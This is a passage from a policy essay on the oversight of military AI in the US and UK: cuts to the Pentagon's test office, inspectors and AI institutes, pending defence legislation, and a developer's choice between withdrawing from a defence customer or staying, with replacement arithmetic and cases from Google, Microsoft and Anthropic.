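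For major weapon programmes, the director approves the operational test plan, then reports to the Secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon worked. A programme normally can't go into full production before that report. The department may still buy a weapon that did badly, but Congress will know the test results.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he argued that redundant work outside the office's legal duties was slowing the delivery of the best systems to troops. The order left the office with 30 civilians and 15 military staff, compared with the 82 civilians and 12 military staff that a defence official told DefenseScoop it had before. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year,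 according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

The office oversaw 173 programmes in 2025. Even if every employee worked on them, the average load would have risen from about 1.8 programmes per person to 3.8. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. A halted support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. The office also lost secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified work, which often includes military AI.

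The office already tests AI inside the weapons on its list, and a department manual from December 2024 covers how to do it. But a general-purpose model bought through a cloud subscription or an other transaction agreement may never be added. The director can add programmes, so a developer worried about how the department tests its model could ask for it to be included, though the director may well refuse given the workload.

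Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft defence bill would give the office a new duty to ensure that autonomous and AI systems work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". But the department's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, so a developer should not treat the new duty as a safeguard until it is funded.

### What inspectors, auditors and AI institutes can see

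Other bodies can also look at a dispute, but none of them can order the department to stop using a model.

| Body | What it may see of classified military use | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon testing office | Records and test data for the programmes it oversees | Refusing to approve a test plan |
| Defense Department inspector general | Nearly everything, though the Secretary can block some inquiries into sensitive operations and must then tell Congress | Investigating with subpoenas and reporting |
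| GAO | Many classified programmes, but much less of what intelligence agencies do | Reporting to Congress |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The model, if the developer shares it; no general right to see how the military uses it | Publishing test results |
| UK AI Security Institute | The same | The same |
| Armed services and intelligence committees | Classified briefings and documents | Subpoenas, withholding money and changing the law |

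The inspector general has the best access for investigating a complaint about misuse, such as an analyst using a model to track Americans. But the president can dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump removed the Defense Department's along with more than a dozen others. GAO is better protected because it works for Congress, but it typically takes months to produce a report.

The AI institutes know the most about frontier models. The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Congress still has not formally authorised the institute, and that a House draft bill would do so, with $100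 million a year for three years.

A developer and the department could agree to let the American institute run their safety test. The department would supply realistic prompts, the institute would count the errors and refusals, and both sides would accept the result. The department already takes the institute's parent seriously enough that Emil Michael cited one of the parent's evaluations to senators in May 2026 as evidence of America's lead over China. The institute would have to test the government's version of the model, not the public one. It is independent of the Pentagon but not of the administration, because its head answers, through the Commerce Secretary, to the same president as Hegseth.

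Private auditors would avoid that problem. The House draft would have made the largest developers hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, relies on independent verification organisations. These auditors would check whether a developer follows its own safety plans, but they would not see what an army does with the model.

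### Where legislation stands in December 2026

The annual National Defense Authorization Act is the most likely place for rules on military AI, because Congress passes one every year. The act for fiscal year 2026, already law, requires the department to build a common framework for assessing AI models. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA* that the framework isn't due until June 2027 and the first assessments until January 2028. By then the department will probably have replaced most of the models it uses today. The requirement covers only systems with at least 500 users a year, so it could miss a targeting tool that a few dozen officers use. The act also requires the department to tell Congress within 30 days of waiving the senior review of autonomous weapons.

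Congress has not finished the act for fiscal year 2027. The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House version would set up a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities and, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, a framework for deploying models faster. A Senate vote to begin debate failed in July because Democrats objected to the spending level and the military action against Iran.

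Staff from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since September. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) considers enactment likely, but not before December, and quotes a leading House Democrat who was unsure whether Trump would sign. Its list of the main disputes doesn't include AI, so the AI provisions may survive mostly because the negotiators disagree about other things. The negotiators did not seem to have published a final text by early December.

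**Autonomous weapons.** Liang describes the Senate committee's draft as largely endorsing autonomous weapons. The draft would require that people be able to intervene or shut the weapons down, and that the weapons keep records of how they selected targets. It would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Several Democrats have their own bills. Senator Elissa Slotkin's would forbid autonomous weapons from killing without human authorisation, according to CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI*. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would set requirements for human judgement.

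Definitions could matter more than any of these main rules. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can select *and* engage targets on their own. The *HALO Act* (2026) text from Senator Schiff's office covers weapon systems that can "identify, select, or engage" targets. Because of the "or", a model that only nominates targets might be covered if it counts as part of a weapon system.

The Senate draft would ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the US, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Read literally, this would stop the analyst who wanted to know where 300 phones near a naval base were overnight. But Liang considers the draft less specific on domestic surveillance than the rival Democratic bills, and government lawyers can usually interpret unspecific text in the government's favor.

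**Supplier exclusion.** In March the House voted along party lines to reject an amendment by Representative Sam Liccardo that would have barred agencies from retaliating against companies that limit the use of their products, according to Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026). Under a narrower proposal by Representative George Whitesides, included in an amendment list from the House Armed Services Committee, American suppliers with a security clearance would receive notice of a supply chain risk finding and a chance to respond.

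The Whitesides amendment probably wouldn't have helped Anthropic, since the D.C. Circuit thought a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. An amendment requiring evidence of malicious intent would do much more, because it would override the court's reading of the statute. The department could still drop an unreliable supplier under ordinary procurement rules.

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that haven't passed by then expire, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. In the Senate, Democrats will need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most legislation requires, and 11 to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls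 the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain.

Oversight will probably change before the law does, because it doesn't need the president's signature. Committee chairs can call hearings and issue subpoenas, and Democrats have promised to examine the Pentagon's contracting. Congress can also use the budget to put pressure on officials. Two sections of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would limit travel funds for Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

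A developer in an ongoing dispute should offer the defence committees a classified briefing and bring its test results. It should expect questions about its own conduct, since Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also plan to look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

### Named officers in the UK

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is broader than the American directive because it applies to AI across the ministry, including systems unrelated to weapons. The UK Defence Journal reports that each major defence organisation has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance with the ministry's ethical principles.

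This lets a worried developer find out whom to write to before anything goes wrong. In the US, by contrast, a model that isn't part of a weapon may have no equivalent official. The ministry's suppliers also have a later handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon considers an important indication of how the ministry expects them to design AI and provide evidence about it.

But these officers work for the organisations whose AI they oversee, so they are more like the official who signs a risk acceptance than the Navy's independent safety authority. The ministry's ethics panel includes outsiders but can only advise. JSP 936 is internal policy, which ministers can rewrite without asking Parliament. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares its standard of "appropriate human oversight" with America's "appropriate levels of human judgment". The first leaves almost as much room for argument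 as the second.

### How much time outside review costs

The usual objection to outside oversight is that adversaries won't wait for it. Michael made a good case for this in May 2026, when he told senators that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating" because of what adversaries can now do and what the US had learned in Iran, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The department wanted to raise one autonomous warfare group's budget from $225 million to $55 billion in a single year. A review process designed for a handful of weapons could easily become a bottleneck.

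Michael put America's lead over China in AI at six to 12 months, so a month of outside testing would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of it. That delay matters, but it doesn't grow with every release. If testers examine one model while the developer trains the next, the department stays a month behind the newest model.

In combat the delays are much shorter and can matter more. Axios reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a "five-second rule", which would guarantee a human operator at least a few seconds to think before an AI weapon fires. Michael hopes that space-based interceptors will hit Chinese missiles within 90 seconds of launch, and five seconds is only about 6% of that. But if 50 drones attacked a base, a separate five-second pause for each would take more than four minutes in total. The rule would need to exempt defence against swarms or let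 one decision cover the whole attack.

There is little evidence on how much delay outside testing causes, but most of it is reassuring. Congressional auditors studied the Pentagon's testing office in 2015 and found few significant disputes and only limited increases in cost and schedule. Hegseth estimated how much money his cuts would save, but there seems to be no public estimate of the time they would save. Critics also tend to blame testers for delays caused by flaws in the product. For example, a three-day test might find that a model mislabels hospitals, and the repair might then take six weeks.

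In an emergency, the department can use a model for some purposes while testers finish examining it for others. The Navy similarly distinguishes sea trials from unrestricted operations. For example, an outside tester could clear a new model for summarising reports after a week and for nominating targets under close supervision after a month. If the department couldn't wait that long, a named official could approve the use for 30 days, and any extension would need the tester's agreement.

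## Withdrawing from the work or staying on worse terms

If the customer won't change its mind and no outside body settles the dispute, a developer can leave or stay on terms it thinks are unsafe. The main argument for staying is that a less careful supplier would replace it. This argument is often an excuse, but it is sometimes true, and a developer can check it with simple arithmetic.

### The replacement argument

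The expected harm from staying is S. If the developer leaves, another supplier takes over with probability r and does harm R, so the expected harm from leaving is r × R. On this comparison, the developer should stay if S is smaller than r × R.

Suppose the target-nominating model makes 10,000 nominations a year and mislabels a protected site once in every 2,000. Staying then leads to 5 wrong labels a year (S). A rival's model that errs once in every 1,000 would produce 10 (R). If there is a 90% chance that the department hires the rival, leaving leads to an expected 0.9 × 10 = 9 wrong labels a year, four more than staying. Leaving does less harm only if the chance of replacement is below 50%.

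The answer changes easily with the assumptions (all of these numbers are invented):

| Assumption | Wrong labels in the first year if the developer stays | If it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 5 | 9 |
| The chance of replacement is only 40% | 5 | 4 |
| The customer cuts the developer's tests, and its error rate doubles | 10 | 9 |
| Without any model, analysts do the work and mislabel one site in 500 | 5 | 11 |
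| Replacement takes six months, and nobody does the work meanwhile | 5 | 4.5 |
| Replacement takes six months, and the customer keeps using the old model meanwhile | 5 | 7 |

The case with fewer tests matters most for a developer whose customer is demanding concessions. S has to be the harm under the new terms, though the developer may be tempted to use the old ones. A developer that has given up everything that made it more careful than its rivals can no longer claim that it is staying to keep those rivals out.

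The case with the analysts shows how to count the benefit of the work. The simple comparison leaves out the harm that occurs if nobody replaces the developer and people do the job worse by hand. With that harm included, the harm from leaving is r × R + (1 − r) × H, where H is the harm without any model. Here that is 9 + 0.1 × 20 = 11. H could be very large for defending a base against drones, but it is probably close to zero for mass surveillance, because nobody could read all the records without a model.

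The chance of replacement, r, depends heavily on the number of rivals. If each rival independently has a 50% chance of taking the job, r is 50% with one rival, 87.5% with three and over 99% with seven. The Defense Department named eight companies in its May 2026 agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*. Some of the eight mainly sell chips or cloud computing, but r is now close to 100% for ordinary work.

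However, the rivals' decisions aren't really independent, since each may stay only because it expects the others to. The argument would also justify too much, since an arms dealer could use it to defend selling to almost anyone. Many people think a company is more responsible for what it does itself than for what a competitor does afterwards. This is an objection of principle, so no value of r can refute it.

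Precedent and influence are harder to quantify. A company that gives in to a threat will probably face another, while one that leaves may make it easier for the next company to refuse. Staying gives a developer a chance to argue for better tests, but if it can't name something it has changed in the past year, it is probably overestimating its influence. OpenAI can point to the ban on domestic surveillance that it won in March 2026.

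### Google's two withdrawals

In 2018, Google let its Project Maven contract lapse after about 4,000 employees signed a petition. Palantir took over the work, which has grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. People who had warned that someone else would do the work were right. It is much harder to tell whether Palantir did it less carefully, because no public comparison of the two companies' error rates exists.

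The withdrawal did change Google's policy for several years. The company published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms. It removed that pledge in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the department use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. About 600 employees objected in an open letter, which later reached around a thousand signatures.

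Nolan (2026) explains in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* why the staff had less power this time. Layoffs have made workers easier to ignore, and a former employee who resigned over Maven says Google closed many of the internal mailing lists that people had used to organise. Google can also now make the replacement argument by pointing out that its competitors have signed similar terms.

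Google's other withdrawal was much quieter. The department was offering $100 million in prizes for software that turns spoken commands into instructions for drone swarms. Google's entry advanced, but on 11 February 2026 the company told the government it was dropping out. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review, though Google's official reason was a lack of resources.

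Palantir, OpenAI and xAI had also got past the first round, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*, so Google's withdrawal probably didn't slow the project much. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) revealed that even Anthropic had submitted a proposal. The proposal may be consistent with Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, since a person would give the swarm its orders. But one order BGR mentions, to hold position unless a threat crosses a certain line, would leave the drones to judge what counts as a threat.

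Dropping out doesn't seem to have hurt Google's relationship with the department, which signed the classified deal about ten weeks later. So a developer that objects to one project can sometimes leave it and keep the customer, especially before it has promised to deliver anything. The drawback was that Google kept quiet about its reasons. The department learned nothing about what was wrong with the project, and other companies had no example to follow until Bloomberg found out about the withdrawal.

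The classified deal may also undo part of the withdrawal. If the department is allowed to use Gemini for any lawful purpose, it could try to build something similar with it. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that today's models are too large and slow to run inside a drone, but that will probably change.

### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company reviewed its own business records, including invoices and emails, but not the customer's data, and found evidence for parts of the report. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services (*Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).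 Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

The data had apparently gone before Microsoft cut off access. The unit seems to have moved it out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the article, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud, according to a Guardian extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Microsoft took 50 days to act, which is fast for a large company but left enough time to copy the files. The unit may have lost some useful AI tools, but it probably did not lose the recordings.

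Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that other Israeli defence units had since also moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google. Both sides reportedly want to renew Microsoft's contract at the end of the year, but on a smaller scale. The head of Microsoft Israel left after an investigation into whether his office had been open with headquarters about the military's use of Microsoft's systems.

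The Israeli government would say that the unit's work prevents terrorist attacks. It now has more reason to prefer Amazon and Google, which reportedly can't suspend its access under the Nimbus contract. If they can't, R is higher than it looks, because nobody could make the replacement provider stop after another newspaper report.

The withdrawal had clearer effects inside Microsoft. *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that when the review ended in 2026, the company announced an anonymous channel for reporting misuse and stricter checks before deals with security agencies. These checks probably matter more than cancelling the subscriptions, because they happen before a customer depends on the service. But neither Microsoft nor its outside law firm examined the military's data, so the company still depends largely on journalists and its own staff to discover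 misuse.

### Removing Claude from the Defense Department

Anthropic refused a contract term and offered to help with a handover, and the department then excluded it, so Anthropic did not exactly withdraw. The case is still the best evidence on how quickly a large customer can replace a model it depends on.

In early March 2026, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave its components 180 days, until about the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. The order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Only Davies could grant exemptions, for critical work with no viable alternative.

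Meanwhile, the department was using Claude in the war against Iran. *Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the model was probably analysing intelligence and helping to plan operations. Palantir's Maven system also contained prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, so engineers couldn't simply switch to another model.

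In June, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 10 September, Emil Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In October, after an appeals court had upheld the exclusion, a spokesperson said that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). The removal took about seven months, slightly longer than planned. The department kept using Claude in the meantime, so the delay did little to reduce any harm.

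On Maven, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok have replaced Claude. Michael says users like the new versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and find Grok much faster. He has a strong incentive to say so, but he may be right, and a more capable replacement could make fewer mistakes than Claude did. Another official told Vincent that they get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official was mostly complaining about GenAI.mil, where they can't build agents or connect the model to email.

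It isn't clear whether R turned out higher than S. OpenAI kept some limits and controls, while xAI reportedly accepted no restrictions. A developer should therefore estimate R from the suppliers that would probably get the work. In the earlier example, if ChatGPT handled 60% of the nominations at Claude's error rate and Grok handled 40% at twice that rate, R would be 7 (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10) instead of 10.

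The exclusion probably also made developers easier to replace in future, because the department no longer relies on a single model. Other developers have seen what happened to the company that refused.

### Mythos

For some products, though, the government had no easy substitute. On 7 April, about a month after the removal order, Anthropic announced a programme to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed senior officials, gave government partners access and offered national security customers free help. According to evidence before the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei had "productive and constructive" talks with White House officials on 17 April. News outlets reported that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model. They also reported that NASA had begun deploying it, weeks after cutting off at least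 some of its access to Anthropic's services.

Mythos did not end the exclusion. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed it despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). But r clearly depends on the product. A developer may have almost no bargaining power when it offers a general assistant, but a lot when it offers a model that finds security flaws better than its rivals' models. This power may last only a few months, until competitors catch up.

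### The effects on revenue and staff

Anthropic told the court that the full penalties could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50% to 100%. It didn't face the full penalties for long, because the March injunction blocked most of them. Microsoft's lawyers had also concluded that Microsoft could keep offering Claude to customers other than the Defense Department. Anthropic's revenue grew that spring, so it doesn't seem to have lost the billions it feared, although nobody knows how much faster it would have grown without the dispute.

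The civilian agencies that dropped Claude had paid almost nothing for it, because Anthropic had offered it to them for $1 per agency for a year, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. The loss of users was more serious, since the Department of Health and Human Services alone had given Claude to all its staff in December.

The other companies lost some goodwill by staying. Nolan reports that OpenAI's deal led to customer boycotts and at least one senior resignation, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic". Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reports that a Google director resigned in June over the military contracts. EconoTimes reported in October that two Google DeepMind researchers had also left.

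These are small numbers for companies of this size, and Google kept its contract. But even a few resignations can matter if the people who leave are the ones who would have insisted on another week of testing. S then rises after the developer has decided to stay, so a company that stays should check after six months who has left its safety teams and compare S with r × R again. It should also write down in advance what would make it leave, such as the customer cancelling an agreed test. Otherwise it will probably keep making concessions because each is only slightly worse than the last.

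### An orderly exit

A developer that leaves mid-contract may be in breach, so the best time to leave is usually when the contract comes up for renewal, which is when Google left Maven. The developer should tell the customer early and ask for a list of everything the customer uses the model for. A team that uses it to summarise reports may need two weeks to switch, while a system like Maven may need more than the 180 days the department allowed.

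The handover is also the developer's last chance to reduce R. The developer can give the customer its test cases and a list of known failures, including the conditions in which they occur, such as field hospitals at night. If this helps the rival cut its wrong labels from 10 a year to 6, then leaving leads to 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 wrong labels a year instead of 9, which is nearly as good as staying. The developer may dislike helping a competitor, but withholding the tests would be inconsistent with its concern about the hospitals. The customer should run both models on the same tasks for a few weeks before it switches off the old one.

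Some users need support for longer than others. Civilian agencies gave their staff almost no warning when they cut off Claude in February, though the health department preserved users' histories. If a model helps defend hospital networks or warn of incoming missiles, stopping it overnight could do more harm than whatever the developer objects to. The developer should keep that service running under the old limits until the replacement has passed its tests, and keep responding to fault reports.

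The developer should not help the customer continue the use that made it leave. Helping to move a surveillance database to another supplier is close to taking part in the surveillance. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* alleges that Microsoft helped to transfer Unit 8200's data to Israel. The developer can return the customer's data without rebuilding the tools that search it.

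Finally, the developer has to decide what to say in public. Access Now complains that Microsoft never disclosed which services it had cut and which remained, so outsiders can't tell how much changed. Amodei, by contrast, made his offer of a smooth handover in public, as ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* reported. A good notice would contain both kinds of information:

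"We will stop supplying our model for target nomination on 1 June because the customer has cancelled the agreed safety test. We will support missile warning and network defence until 1 December. We have given the customer our test results. Another supplier may take over target nomination, and we do not know how it will perform."

The customer should see the notice beforehand and may remove classified details, but not the reason for leaving. In the notice's last sentence, the developer admits that the work will probably continue. This is a little embarrassing, but leaving it out would let readers assume that the danger is over.
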